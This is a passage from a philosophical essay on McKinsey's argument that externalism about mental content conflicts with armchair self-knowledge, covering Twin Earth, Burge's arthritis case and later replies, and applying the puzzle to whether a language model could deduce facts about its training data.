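# McKinsey's argument about externalism and self-knowledge, applied to AI systems

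## Externalism, self-knowledge and how a language model is trained

In *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access* (1991), Michael McKinsey argued that two views many philosophers hold together are inconsistent. One is externalism, the view that what a thought is about, and so its content, depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. The other is that people can know what they are thinking without investigating the outside world. McKinsey argued that if both were true, a person could deduce by reflection alone facts about the world that people can only learn by investigating it.

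The original puzzle concerns people, but it can be restated for a neural network. Suppose a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue text, outputs the sentence "I have the concept of water". Suppose too that the sentence is true, and that philosophical reasoning shows that nobody could have this concept without some connection to real water. Could the model then deduce that its training was connected to real water? Its developers would ordinarily answer that question by looking at the training data and finding out where it came from, but the deduction would not require them to do so.

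### Externalism

The traditional view, which philosophers associate with Descartes, is that what a person thinks depends only on what goes on inside that person. Externalists deny this, and their best-known argument uses a science-fiction thought experiment.

In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth in almost every respect. Some of its people speak English. The liquid in its lakes and seas has a long, complicated formula, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H2O. It tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water. Putnam considered the year 1750, before chemists on either planet could analyse the liquid. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a counterpart on Twin Earth. Ignoring the water in their bodies, the two may be exact duplicates, with the same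 feelings and the same interior monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, and Twin Oscar's refers to XYZ. Neither man could have explained the difference, which Putnam supposed their scientific communities would have needed about fifty years to discover.

Putnam argues that the words already differed in 1750 because of how speakers explain such a word. Somebody points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass holds what local speakers have mostly been calling "water", rather than gin, for example. What counts as the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. So an English speaker in 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody alive could have detected.

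So far this is a result about reference, which is what a word picks out. Externalists want a result about content, which is roughly what a person thinks, such as "that water is wet" in "Oscar thinks that water is wet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) supplies the missing step. On a view that goes back to Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap, a term's meaning determines what it refers to, so two terms that refer to different things must differ in meaning. The twins' words refer to different liquids, so the words differ in meaning. But the twins are alike inside, so something outside them must help determine what their words mean. Externalists apply the same reasoning to thoughts. In McKinsey's telling, Oscar believes that water is wet, while his twin, "Toscar", has no beliefs about water and instead believes that "twater" is wet.

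Putnam had not gone quite that far in 1975. His slogan that "meanings" just ain't in the head was about words. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, although his word "elm" referred only to elms. In the later debate, "concept" instead means a mental item that has a content and combines with other concepts to form thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* define it. Oscar and Toscar have different concepts in this sense, which is the one that matters for McKinsey's argument.

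In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Burge argued directly about thoughts, using an example that involves no imaginary substance. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also believes, wrongly, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man with the same physical history from birth, feeling the same pains and hearing the same words at the same times, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various ailments outside the joints. In that community, he is not mistaken about his thigh. Burge concludes that he also has no thoughts about arthritis there, since none of his words means arthritis and it is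 hard to see how he could have acquired the concept.

The two situations differ only in how other people use a word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls the resulting position social externalism, the view that the contents of beliefs, intentions and the like depend essentially on the norms of the thinker's social environment. There are real examples too. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", so a Briton and an American who know nothing about salad may be alike in every relevant inner respect and still be thinking about different leaves.

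Some philosophers reject these thought experiments. Others accept them and add a second kind of content, "narrow content", which inner states fix by themselves. On one version, narrow content is a function that takes an environment as input and returns the content the concept would have there. The threat to self-knowledge supposedly does not arise for narrow content. In most of the debate about McKinsey's argument, however, philosophers grant externalism about ordinary content and ask what follows.

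### Armchair self-knowledge

"Self-knowledge" here means only knowledge of one's own mental states. A course handout, MIT's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, gives the example of a man who lives in Cambridge. His knowledge that he believes he lives there is self-knowledge, but his knowledge that he lives there is not, although it is also about him. Similarly, if a language model knew that its developers had trained it on Wikipedia, it would know a fact about its own history, but this would not be self-knowledge in the narrow sense.

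People seem to come by self-knowledge very easily. They have to watch or ask a friend to find out whether the friend wants lunch, but they can usually tell whether they want lunch themselves without doing either. McKinsey said that people can find out about such states "just by thinking", without an empirical investigation and without assuming anything about the physical world. He was describing how people get this knowledge and did not mean that they are infallible, since they surely make mistakes about what they believe or want. Knowledge gained this way can be called "armchair self-knowledge".

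McKinsey used "privileged access" to mean knowing one's states "in a privileged way that is available to no one else". That phrase combines two ideas, which Alex Byrne separates in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). In Byrne's stricter usage, privileged access means that a person's beliefs about her own mental states are by and large more likely to be knowledge than her beliefs about other people's. In the debate, the term also covers her being better placed than anyone else to know what she thinks. Peculiar access, the other idea, means that she has a way of finding out about her own mental states that she cannot use on anybody else's, and that nobody else can use on hers.

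Neither privileged access nor peculiar access implies the other. A woman who learned her own moods only by watching her behaviour might still know them better than her friends do, because she is always there to watch. Her access would be privileged but not peculiar. If she instead had an inner sense that nobody else could consult but that was wrong half the time, her access would be peculiar but not privileged.

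The distinction matters because, as Byrne has pointed out, McKinsey's argument directly threatens only peculiar access. If externalism forced Oscar to learn what he is thinking the way other people learn it, from what he says and does, he could still be the leading authority on his own thoughts. But he would lose his special method of learning them without observing the world. The deduction needs that method, because if Oscar has to observe the world to learn that he is thinking about water, it is no surprise that he can then draw conclusions about the world.

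McKinsey called armchair knowledge "a priori", meaning knowledge gained without a concerted empirical investigation of the external world. Knowledge from introspection counts in this sense. The label can mislead because many philosophers reserve it for knowledge that does not rest on experience at all, such as knowledge of arithmetic, and introspection looks like a kind of experience. The MIT handout questions the term and prefers "from the armchair". McKinsey's argument needs only the looser sense, though a network's knowledge of itself might fare differently under the stricter one. The argument combines two pieces of supposed armchair knowledge, that a thinker has the concept of water and that having it requires some external condition E, to conclude that E holds.

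### How a language model is trained

A language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function. Its outputs depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and a model may have millions of them or more than a trillion. Engineers start with random weights and change them through training.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software cuts a body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's software splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token that actually comes next in the text, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the right token would have received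 a higher probability. Then it repeats the step, often over trillions of tokens. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write it in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), pretraining maximises

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the network can draw on, and Θ stands for all the weights. Water appears nowhere in this formula. The only thing that shapes the weights is which tokens follow which.

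If a model is trained only on text, any connection it has to water must come from the origin of that text. Developers collect web pages, encyclopedias, books, academic articles and computer code, and have by now used almost the entire internet. People who drank water, swam in it and analysed it wrote a great deal of this material, so a causal chain runs from water through human writers to the model's weights. Many models also learn from images, which adds a second chain through cameras.

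Pretraining yields a network that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Fine-tuning can also give a model a persona and a tone of voice. A further stage, preference tuning, commonly relies on human judgments of the model's outputs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and the training program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead. When a chatbot outputs a sentence that begins with "I", these later stages may have influenced the wording more than anything in the pretraining corpus did.

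Some of the training text has no human author. Developers often use a larger "teacher" model to generate instructions, answers or worked chains of reasoning, and then train a smaller model on the results. The causal chain from water to the smaller model is then longer, passing through people, what they wrote, the teacher's weights and the teacher's output. Whether a chain this long can still carry reference is a matter for theories of reference.

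These facts let us build a Twin Earth case for networks. A corpus of text written before the rise of chemistry would match its Twin Earth counterpart letter for letter, because writers there would have put the word "water" in all the same places. Two networks that began with the same random weights and went through the same training, one on each corpus, would end up with identical weights. If externalism applies to networks as it does to people, one of them might have the concept of water and the other the concept of twin water, even though an engineer who compared their weights would find no difference.

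Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends. Examples and instructions in a prompt can still steer the output, but they don't change the weights, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) points out that whatever the model picks up this way disappears with the session. Developers can also attach an external memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a frozen model with a store of written rules distilled from its earlier attempts at banking tasks. When the rules drew on corrections, the success rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. Some experimental models, such as those in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), keep updating their own weights after release.

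Here, a model's "training history" means the data, rewards and updates that produced its weights, along with the causes of that data. Once the model is frozen, a prompt cannot change this history, but it can contain information about it. If a developer pastes a description of the training data into the prompt, the model receives ordinary evidence, and if it relies on that evidence, it is no longer reasoning from the armchair.

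None of this establishes that a language model has concepts or thoughts. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the claim in its title and considers whether opponents could use externalism to resist it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that, given externalism, a model would not need to know anything about the nature of the things its words refer to. The paper's reply draws on Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who held that a speaker who borrows a word's reference from other people must intend to use the word as they do. The dispute then depends on whether a model can intend anything. Van Duijn and colleagues set out the sceptical case and the replies to it, and researchers remain divided. The question about McKinsey's argument is therefore what a model could deduce about its training if it has the concept of water and thoughts that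 contain it. A reader who is sure that no model has any concepts will reject the deduction's premise "I have the concept of water".

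## McKinsey's argument and its later versions

McKinsey was writing against two externalists, Burge and Donald Davidson, who had argued that their view is compatible with armchair self-knowledge. Davidson argued that we can describe a thought by relating it to things outside the head without placing the thought itself outside the head. McKinsey accepted this but thought it secured very little self-knowledge. For all Davidson had shown, Oscar might know only that some episode was going on in him, and that episode could be indigestion. Philosophers have traditionally claimed that Oscar can also know what he is thinking, for example that he is thinking that water is wet. Burge did set out to defend this traditional claim, so McKinsey concentrated on him.

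### Three claims that cannot all be true

According to McKinsey, Burge has to hold that these claims are consistent:

1. Oscar knows a priori that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. His having this thought necessarily depends on E.
3. Nobody can know E a priori, but only by empirical investigation.

E is the external condition that externalism requires for Oscar to have his thought. McKinsey deliberately left E unspecified, but for now we will take E to be the condition that water exists.

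Suppose that claims 1 and 2 are true, and that Oscar can trace the dependence in claim 2 by reasoning alone. Then he can start from something he knows a priori, add only a priori premises, and deduce E. He also knows a priori whatever he deduces in this way, so he can know a priori that water exists. This contradicts claim 3, so at least one of the three claims must be false.

Burge had already rejected a worse argument that looks similar, which says that because Oscar's thought depends on E, he could not know that he was having it without first knowing E. This assumes that nobody can know something without first knowing everything that follows from it. That is false, because infinitely many things follow from anything we know, and we have never considered most of them. McKinsey agreed with Burge, and his own argument requires only that Oscar could go on to work out E, not that he know it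 beforehand.

### What "depends" means

The contradiction appears only if Oscar can trace the dependence by reasoning, so everything turns on what "depends" means in claim 2.

It might mean metaphysical necessity: the world could not have been one in which Oscar has the thought and E is false. Kripke argued that people can discover some necessary truths only by investigation. Water, for example, could not have been anything other than H2O, but chemists had to discover this. If the link between Oscar's thought and E is like this, the three claims are consistent. Oscar can know what he is thinking and still be unable to deduce E, because he does not know about the link.

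McKinsey thought that Burge was tacitly relying on this reading, and cited an analogy Burge had used as evidence. Descartes found that he could be certain of his own existence and thoughts while doubting that he had a body, and inferred that he could exist without one. Antoine Arnauld objected that the inference fails. Descartes' inability to deduce that he has a body may reveal something about his concepts, but it does not show what he is made of. Perhaps he could not have existed without his body, or without his particular parents, even though he could not have discovered this by reflection.

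McKinsey granted all this and replied that it makes externalism trivial. Kripke also argued, plausibly, that nobody could have had different biological parents. If so, Oscar's thinking that water is wet metaphysically requires that his mother existed. But so does every other state he is ever in, including his thinking that 2 + 2 = 4, so the requirement has nothing to do with water. Similarly, a language model needs computer hardware to produce any output, whatever the output is about. If "depends" means only this, even Descartes' followers could agree that every mental state depends on external things.

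McKinsey therefore proposed that externalists must mean conceptual implication. One proposition conceptually implies another if somebody could correctly deduce the second from the first using only self-evident rules of inference and extra premises that are necessary or conceptual truths knowable a priori. "She is a widow" conceptually implies "she has been married", since anyone who understands the words can make the deduction. On this reading externalism is a substantial view, but by definition Oscar can work out the implication a priori, so the contradiction returns.

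McKinsey (1994) argues in *Accepting the Consequences of Anti-Individualism* that externalists who want to keep armchair self-knowledge face a dilemma. Either their externalism is consistent with such knowledge but trivial, or it is interesting but inconsistent with it.

### Brueckner's reply

By then Anthony Brueckner had published a reply, *What an Anti-Individualist Knows A Priori* (1992). He complained that McKinsey was vague about E and asked for a particular condition to which Burge was committed. The obvious candidate is that water exists, but Burge, unlike some other externalists, did not hold that thinking about water requires water to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the Twin Earth stories assume that suitable contact with water is enough to give Oscar thoughts about water, and that Twin Oscar's contact with XYZ is not. It does not follow that contact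 with water is the only way to get such thoughts. Burge had suggested in 1982 that a solitary thinker on a planet without water might arrive at the concept by theorising about H2O molecules.

The philosopher Ted Warfield declared McKinsey's argument refuted. McKinsey replied that Brueckner had chosen the first side of the dilemma, on which dependence is metaphysical, and had ignored his argument that this option makes externalism trivial.

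McKinsey considered a better response to the triviality charge in 1994, and Brueckner pressed it in 1995. According to this response, externalists are interested in an external condition that is specific to the content of the thought. Water is relevant to what Oscar's thought is about, while his mother is not. McKinsey answered that he had called only the general thesis trivial, that many thoughts depend on external objects, and not such specific claims. He said the specific claims matter only because they support the general thesis.

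This answer seems too quick, because externalists can build the restriction into the general thesis by saying that many thoughts depend on external things *of the kind they are about*, or on people who think about that kind. The thought that 2 + 2 = 4 does not obviously meet that description. McKinsey (2002), in *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access*, reports trying repairs of this sort without success. One of them ignores any external condition that the thinker's existence already guarantees. If the condition is that the thinker is not alone in the universe, then, oddly, a thought counts as external only if the thinker could have existed alone, which no human could. But that problem arises because the condition is so unspecific. Jackman, in *Incompatibility Arguments and Semantic Self Knowledge*, concludes from the triviality argument that externalists should say which objects matter,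 not that the dependence must be conceptual. I think that is the more natural lesson.

### Brown's disjunction

Even if Brueckner was right that water need not exist, something else external might have to. In *The Incompatibility of Anti-Individualism & Privileged Access*, Brown (1995) made the argument harder to escape by weakening E to an either-or claim. Either the concept is of a natural kind and the thinker's environment contains that kind, or the thinker belongs to a community that has the concept. The first option covers Putnam's example and the second covers Burge's. Nobody should be able to establish even this weaker claim by reflection alone.

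Burge's solitary theorist still fits neither half, so Brown restricted the argument to "agnostic" thinkers, meaning those who are unsure whether their concept applies to things of some type although there is a fact about whether it does. An agnostic thinker has no theory of H2O to fix what the concept applies to, so something outside the thinker has to fix it. Noordhof (2004) sets out the resulting argument in *Outsmarting the McKinsey-Brown argument?*. On this version, a thinker can know a priori that she is thinking a certain thought and that she is agnostic about one of its concepts. She can also know a priori that if both are true, then E. She can therefore know E a priori.

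McKinsey made the related observation that Burge's example of the arthritis patient shows, at most, that thinking about arthritis requires other speakers when the thinker understands the concept incompletely. A doctor who understands it completely might not need them. Brown's restriction accommodates this point, but it also adds to what the thinker must know about herself.

Can someone know a priori that they are agnostic about whether a concept applies? Suppose that Oscar confidently calls some things sofas but is unsure about broad, overstuffed armchairs. He may be agnostic, in which case there is a right answer that he does not know. Or his concept may be vague, in which case there is no right answer and nothing external has to supply one. Being unsure presumably feels the same either way. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye pressed the possibility of vagueness, and in 2001 Brown replied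 by stipulating that agnosticism requires a determinate fact. By 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brown had conceded that on this definition Oscar can no longer tell a priori whether he is agnostic. The stipulation had moved the difficulty from the conclusion to a premise, because if other people's usage makes the fact determinate, Oscar must already know something about other people to know that he is agnostic.

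Brown had offered a reason to think that he could know it anyway. To reason reliably with a concept, people must know many of the truths that hold in virtue of it. Someone who does not realise that spoken agreements can be contracts will miss the evidence that two people have made one. Brown suggested that people can know most such truths a priori, including the truth that there is a fact about whether a concept applies in cases where they are unsure.

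Noordhof objected that reliable reasoners need to know these truths but need not know them a priori. They could equally well have learned them by talking to other people and correcting their usage, which is how Burge thinks it usually happens. In a follow-up, *The Transmogrification of A Posteriori Knowledge*, Noordhof explained that if people know a priori whatever comes with having a concept, then facts they learned by observation while acquiring it become a priori knowledge once they have it. On an externalist account of concepts, some of those facts could be about the external world.

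Noordhof also defended a counterexample from Kevin Falvey. Suppose I invent the concept *gliver* and stipulate that it applies to gold and silver. If I am unsure what counts as gold, I am unsure what counts as gliver, but gliver need not be a natural kind and nobody else needs to have the concept. Brown answered that I could tell a priori that my uncertainty about gliver comes entirely from gold and silver. Noordhof replied that I might later forget that I invented the concept, and that the same could be true of many concepts I now have. Then I can deduce only that E holds *or* I invented the concept, and it is not a problem if I can know that a priori.

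### Boghossian's three lines

Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, thought that Brueckner had answered McKinsey effectively and that the argument needed restating. In this version Oscar reasons as follows:

1. If I have the concept *water*, water exists.
2. I do have that concept.
3. So water exists.

The first line is the dependence premise, and the second is the self-knowledge premise. The reasoning is plainly valid, and nobody should be able to know the conclusion a priori. So there must be at least one premise that Oscar cannot know a priori, perhaps because it is false. Boghossian argues that anyone who accepts both externalism and armchair self-knowledge must accept that Oscar knows both premises a priori.

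Oscar knows the second premise through armchair self-knowledge. Boghossian defends the first by asking how Oscar could have acquired the concept *water* if not from water itself. The concept's role in his thinking cannot be enough to make it *water*, because his twin has a different concept with the same role. Nor can he have reached it by theorising, since in the thought experiment he knows no chemistry. He might have got it from other speakers, but then the conclusion becomes that either water exists or other people with the concept do. Boghossian finds it "equally unpalatable" that Oscar could know this from the armchair. He adds that not everybody can have got the concept from somebody else.

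This is meant to show that the dependence premise is true. Whether Oscar could know it a priori is a separate question. Boghossian's answer relies on what externalists must say about a "Dry Earth", where people seem to see water but there is none. Other philosophers have put a more specific condition in the argument's first line, that the thinker has causally interacted with water. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* rejects arguments of that kind because a person can have the concept of water without any such contact.

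### McKinsey's restatement

McKinsey does not think that anyone can know the dependence premise a priori, which separates McKinsey's argument from those of Brown and Boghossian, although readers often treat the three as one. In the 2002 paper, McKinsey restates externalism as the linguistic claim that many reports of the form "x is thinking that p" logically imply that something outside x exists.

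In his clearest example, Dave, a new graduate student, has not yet met Larry, the department chairman. He sees Larry sweeping the seminar room in old clothes and says "That janitor is certainly hardworking". McKinsey tells a colleague "Dave thinks that Larry is a janitor". On his view, the name "Larry" contributes only Larry himself to this report and does not describe how Dave thinks of him. The report therefore states a relation between two men, and it could not be true if Larry did not exist. McKinsey (2001), in *The Semantic Basis of Externalism*, argues that this kind of fact about the meanings of words was always the main evidence for externalism. An externalist who says that the dependence is merely metaphysical has given up that evidence.

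The same paper suggests a different E for "water". McKinsey prefers the view that someone could have the concept even if water did not exist. The word might mean something like "liquid of the same kind as the thirst-quenching stuff in the rivers and lakes of this planet", in which case the external object would be the Earth. So Brueckner's point that water need not exist does not undermine McKinsey's own argument.

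Why does McKinsey deny that the dependence premise is a priori? The conditional "if Dave is thinking that Larry is a janitor, then Larry exists" is itself about Larry, and on McKinsey's view there would be no such proposition without him. To know it, a person would already have to know that Larry exists. McKinsey thinks that the claim about water is empirical for the same sort of reason. His argument needs only this principle:

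*If a person can know P a priori, and P logically implies Q, then she can know Q a priori.*

Boghossian's version uses a weaker principle, which also requires that the person be able to know a priori that if P then Q. McKinsey claims that his example meets this extra requirement. He argues that the only obstacle to knowing the conditional a priori is not knowing whether the things that P is about exist. If Dave could know a priori that he was thinking that Larry is a janitor, he would already know that those things exist, and he could derive the conditional by logic.

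Jackman doubts that this is an improvement. By the 1991 definition, P conceptually implies E only if a chain of a priori steps leads from P to E. If there were such a chain, it seems that somebody could know a priori that if P then E, which McKinsey now denies. The 2002 paper can avoid this problem by relying on what thought reports mean instead of on the old definition, but then it needs the strong principle above, and externalists have a reason to reject that too. Burge holds that people normally only partly understand their concepts. In Jackman's example, a chess novice can know that she is thinking about a king without knowing that she is thinking about a piece that can castle, even if being able to castle is part of the concept.

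McLaughlin and Tye object to a different part of the argument. They agree that nobody could have a thought with Cicero himself as part of its content unless Cicero existed, but hold that Jones can know a priori that he is thinking that Cicero is an orator. McKinsey replies that these claims are consistent only if the report "Jones is thinking that Cicero is an orator" does not attribute a thought with Cicero himself in its content, and then it is unclear why McLaughlin and Tye consider the report externalist. He has a point if names work as he says. But the argument now depends on a disputed theory of what names contribute to reports of thought, and that theory is not part of Boghossian's three-line version.

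### What has to go

Each of these arguments is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which derives an absurd result from a set of assumptions. A successful reductio shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. In 1991 McKinsey wrote only that "something has to give", and Boghossian also declined to choose between externalism and armchair self-knowledge. By 2002 McKinsey thought the linguistic evidence for externalism was strong enough to show that people do not always have armchair knowledge of what they are thinking. He kept a narrower claim, that people have armchair knowledge of whatever features make a thought the thought it is, and concluded that those features must be internal.

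Boghossian discusses a simpler argument with the same structure, which Stephen Schiffer suggested to him. If I have toothache, then teeth exist; I have toothache; therefore teeth exist. Almost nobody would accept that I can know a priori that teeth exist. Boghossian denies that I can know the second premise without investigation. I can tell that I have a toothachey sort of pain, but not that the pain is in a tooth, since a toothless person might also insist on having toothache. It is much less obvious whether "I have the concept of water" should be treated the same way.

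Critics can resist the argument at many points. They can reject externalism, or confine it to some kinds of content and claim armchair knowledge only of the rest. They can accept externalism but deny that it yields a dependence premise, as Brueckner did for the simplest choice of E, or accept the premise but deny that anyone can know it a priori. The self-knowledge premise might also be empirical, like the claim about the tooth. Nuccetelli, in *What Anti-Individualists Cannot Know A Priori*, argues that no single sense of "a priori" makes all the steps work. Other critics grant that Oscar knows both premises a priori but deny that deducing the conclusion gives him any new reason to believe it, which they call a failure of transmission. A few philosophers accept that Oscar can know from his armchair that E holds, and try to explain why that is less absurd than it sounds.

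## Whether externalism's dependence claim can be known a priori

The dependence premise in Boghossian's version of the argument is "If I have the concept of water, then water exists". Even if this premise is necessarily true, Oscar can use it to deduce that water exists only if he can know a priori that it is true.

Kripke's example of water and H2O shows that a truth can be necessary and still take investigation to discover. On Kripke's account, we know by reflection that if water is H2O, then it is necessarily H2O, but we need chemistry to know that it is H2O. The dependence premise might be knowable by reflection alone, like the truth that widows have been married, or knowing it might also require empirical investigation.

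Whether the dependence claim can be known a priori depends partly on why externalists accept it. Some hold a causal theory of content, on which a concept is about water because of its causal links to water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the claim would then be a priori only if some causal theory of content were itself a priori, which is contentious. The Twin Earth thought experiment looks like a better source of a priori support, because it can be carried out without empirical research.

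### When a Twin Earth test works

Boghossian asks what conditions a word must meet for a Twin Earth thought experiment to apply to it. If Oscar could know a priori that "water" meets those conditions, he could also know a priori that his concept depends on his surroundings.

First, Oscar must intend "water" to name a natural kind, whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. If he used "water" as people use "refreshment", for anything that serves a certain purpose, a difference in chemistry would not affect what he meant. Second, Oscar must have no views about the liquid's chemistry. If he believed that it was H2O and his twin believed that it was XYZ, they would not be duplicates. Third, his concept must be atomic, meaning that it is not defined in terms of other concepts. If "water" just meant "tasteless, odourless liquid that flows in rivers and taps", what it applied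 to would depend on the concepts in that definition, and Putnam would have had to base his thought experiment on one of them instead.

Boghossian argues that Oscar can know all of this a priori. If Oscar has a priori self-knowledge at all, he can know whether he intends to name a kind and whether he has beliefs about chemistry, since these are facts about his own intentions and beliefs. He may not know whether he succeeds in naming a kind, but this condition concerns only what he is trying to do.

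It is less clear whether atomicity can be known a priori. Philosophers have often spent years looking for a concept's definition before deciding that it had none. Boghossian replies that a fact can be very hard to discover and still be a priori, like many mathematical theorems. He also cannot see how information about the outside world could bear on whether a concept has internal structure. This does not quite settle the matter, since a fact might be entirely about Oscar's mind even though he could learn it only from a psychologist's experiments. But critics have found more serious problems in other parts of the argument.

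### Whether the word must really name a kind

Speakers can intend a word to name a natural kind and fail. Putnam's example is "jade", which turned out to cover two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Putnam already knew that "water" names H2O when he told his Twin Earth story. Perhaps a Twin Earth test works only on words that do name a natural kind. If so, Oscar could not know a priori that it works on "water".

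Boghossian replies that the test does not require the word to name anything. If a word names nothing on Earth, we can still imagine a twin planet where people exactly like us use the same word and it does name something. What the word applies to then differs between the two planets, so the test gives a result, just as it does for "water".

But Boghossian sees that this reply leads to a harder objection. If empty words can pass the test, then passing it does not show that the stuff exists. Oscar cannot tell by reflection whether the concept he expresses with "water" is the one the word expresses when there is no water. To rule this out, he seems to need to know already that there is water. Boghossian responds by arguing that externalists have to deny that an empty word of this sort expresses any concept. So his case that the premise is a priori needs this claim about empty words as well as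 the three conditions.

William Larkin argues in *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* that empirical knowledge is needed even earlier. When Boghossian first lists what the thought experiment presupposes, he begins with what he calls the least controversial item, that water and the liquid on Twin Earth are different substances. He does not return to this item when he argues that the conditions can be known a priori.

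We easily accept that such a liquid is possible because we know some chemistry, but Oscar can't use chemistry if his reasoning is to be a priori. He has to describe a possible liquid that is different from water, whatever water turns out to be, and that nobody could tell from water by its look, taste and other obvious properties. Having stipulated that the liquid is different, he cannot also stipulate that it seems exactly the same, because there may be nothing more to being water than having those obvious properties. Weeds are like this. A plant that is just like a weed in every way that matters to gardeners is a weed, whatever its biology, so nobody could tell a Twin Earth story about weeds. To know that water is not like weeds in this respect, Oscar has to know something about the stuff his word actually refers to.

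Boghossian could appeal to atomicity, since an atomic concept does not mean "tasteless, odourless liquid". Larkin thinks this confuses how a concept is built with what it applies to. Someone might first learn the concept of a bachelor, then learn "unmarried" as covering bachelors and spinsters, and "male" as covering bachelors and husbands. Her concept of a bachelor has no parts, yet it applies to exactly the unmarried men. An atomic concept of water might likewise apply to any liquid with the right obvious properties.

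Larkin seems to be right about the premise as it stands. But Oscar can still know, without investigating anything, that *if* his word "water" names a kind with a hidden nature, then a liquid with a different nature would not be water, and a duplicate of him who had grown up with that liquid instead would have a different concept. As in Kripke's account of "water is H2O", reflection is enough to know the conditional, but it takes science to find out whether the "if" clause is true.

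A conference handout by Larkin (2003), *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Brains in Vats*, contains a more ambitious argument that nobody can know a priori of *any* concept that it depends on the surroundings. To know this about a concept, a person must know that she would lack it in some possible world that differs from the actual one in a relevant way. But to know that a world differs from the actual one in some respect, she must know what the actual one is like in that respect, which requires investigation. The second requirement looks too strong. A prisoner who does not know today's temperature can describe a possible day ten degrees warmer than today and know that the two days differ in temperature. Likewise, Oscar can describe a world where the liquid in the lakes has a different nature from the liquid in the actual lakes, if there is any, without knowing the nature of either.

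### Getting the concept without the stuff

Other critics say the simple premise is false because people could get the concept of water in other ways. If so, Oscar would have to know all the possible ways before he could know what having the concept requires.

Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, imagines a community under an illusion. Its members all believe that a certain liquid fills their lakes and rivers, but none of them has ever seen or drunk it. They do have chemistry, however, and not all of their other beliefs are illusory. Burge thinks their talk and chemical analyses might still be enough to give them the concept of water rather than twin water. He adds in a footnote that a sufficiently precise thinker could introduce a concept of a natural kind without any causal contact with it, as scientists seem to do when they anticipate a substance. Dmitri Mendeleev, for example, described the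 element now called germanium about fifteen years before anyone isolated it. Later writers turned these remarks into the story of the solitary theorist who hypothesises H2O.

Burge finds it "incredible" that someone ignorant of water's nature, and indifferent to it, could have the concept of water if there were no water and no community of other speakers. Nothing about such a person would make his word mean water instead of twin water, or any number of other things. Brown and Boghossian's either-or condition comes from this argument, which Burge seems to make by reflection alone. According to Boghossian, however, Burge has said in conversation that we need empirical information to know whether a Twin Earth test works on a given word.

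Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye accept that a deduction of McKinsey's form would be good, but they deny that any instance of it is sound. McKinsey describes them as holding that a thought about water depends on external things by a metaphysical necessity that nobody can discover a priori. Derek Ball's *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* explains how they arrived at one version of the dependence condition. Colin McGinn had proposed that a thinker must have interacted with samples of a natural kind to have an atomic concept of it. McLaughlin and Tye objected that Burge's deluded chemists have never encountered water, although their concept of it seems as atomic as ours. They suggested that contact with its ingredients, hydrogen and oxygen, would be enough.

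Ball found that this condition needed another revision. The chemists might go on to theorise about mirabilite, a crystal that contains water. They have never encountered water, one of its ingredients, yet it is implausible that they can think about water but not about mirabilite. So the condition has to allow contact with the ingredients of the ingredients, and so on down. But then it no longer explains the original story, because XYZ might be a compound of ordinary elements that Oscar has encountered many times, and the condition would give no reason to deny that he has his twin's concept.

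Ball thinks that this search for a condition conflates two views. *Content externalism* is the claim that duplicates can think different things. *Concept-possession externalism* is the claim that nobody can have a certain concept without a certain kind of history. Putnam's story supports content externalism. It shows that the people of Twin Earth, as he describes them, lack the concept of water, but not that nobody could have it without having met water. The dependence premise needs this last claim, but a series of such stories could at best support it inductively.

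Ball also offers a counterexample. The planet Unearth has no natural kinds in common with Earth, not even subatomic particles, but it has a liquid that looks and tastes like water. Its people know no chemistry. For religious reasons, they believe that a substance just like their liquid exists on a planet at certain coordinates, and they call that substance "schmwater". By chance, the planet at those coordinates is Earth. Ball holds that "schmwater" expresses the concept of water, although its users have never encountered water or its ingredients, and the person who introduced the word did not get the concept from anyone else. If so, even Brown's either-or condition is false. One could object that the word expresses a different concept of the same substance. Even then, the distinction between the two kinds of externalism, which does not depend on this example, is enough to show that an externalist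 can reject the dependence premise.

### The history of a word

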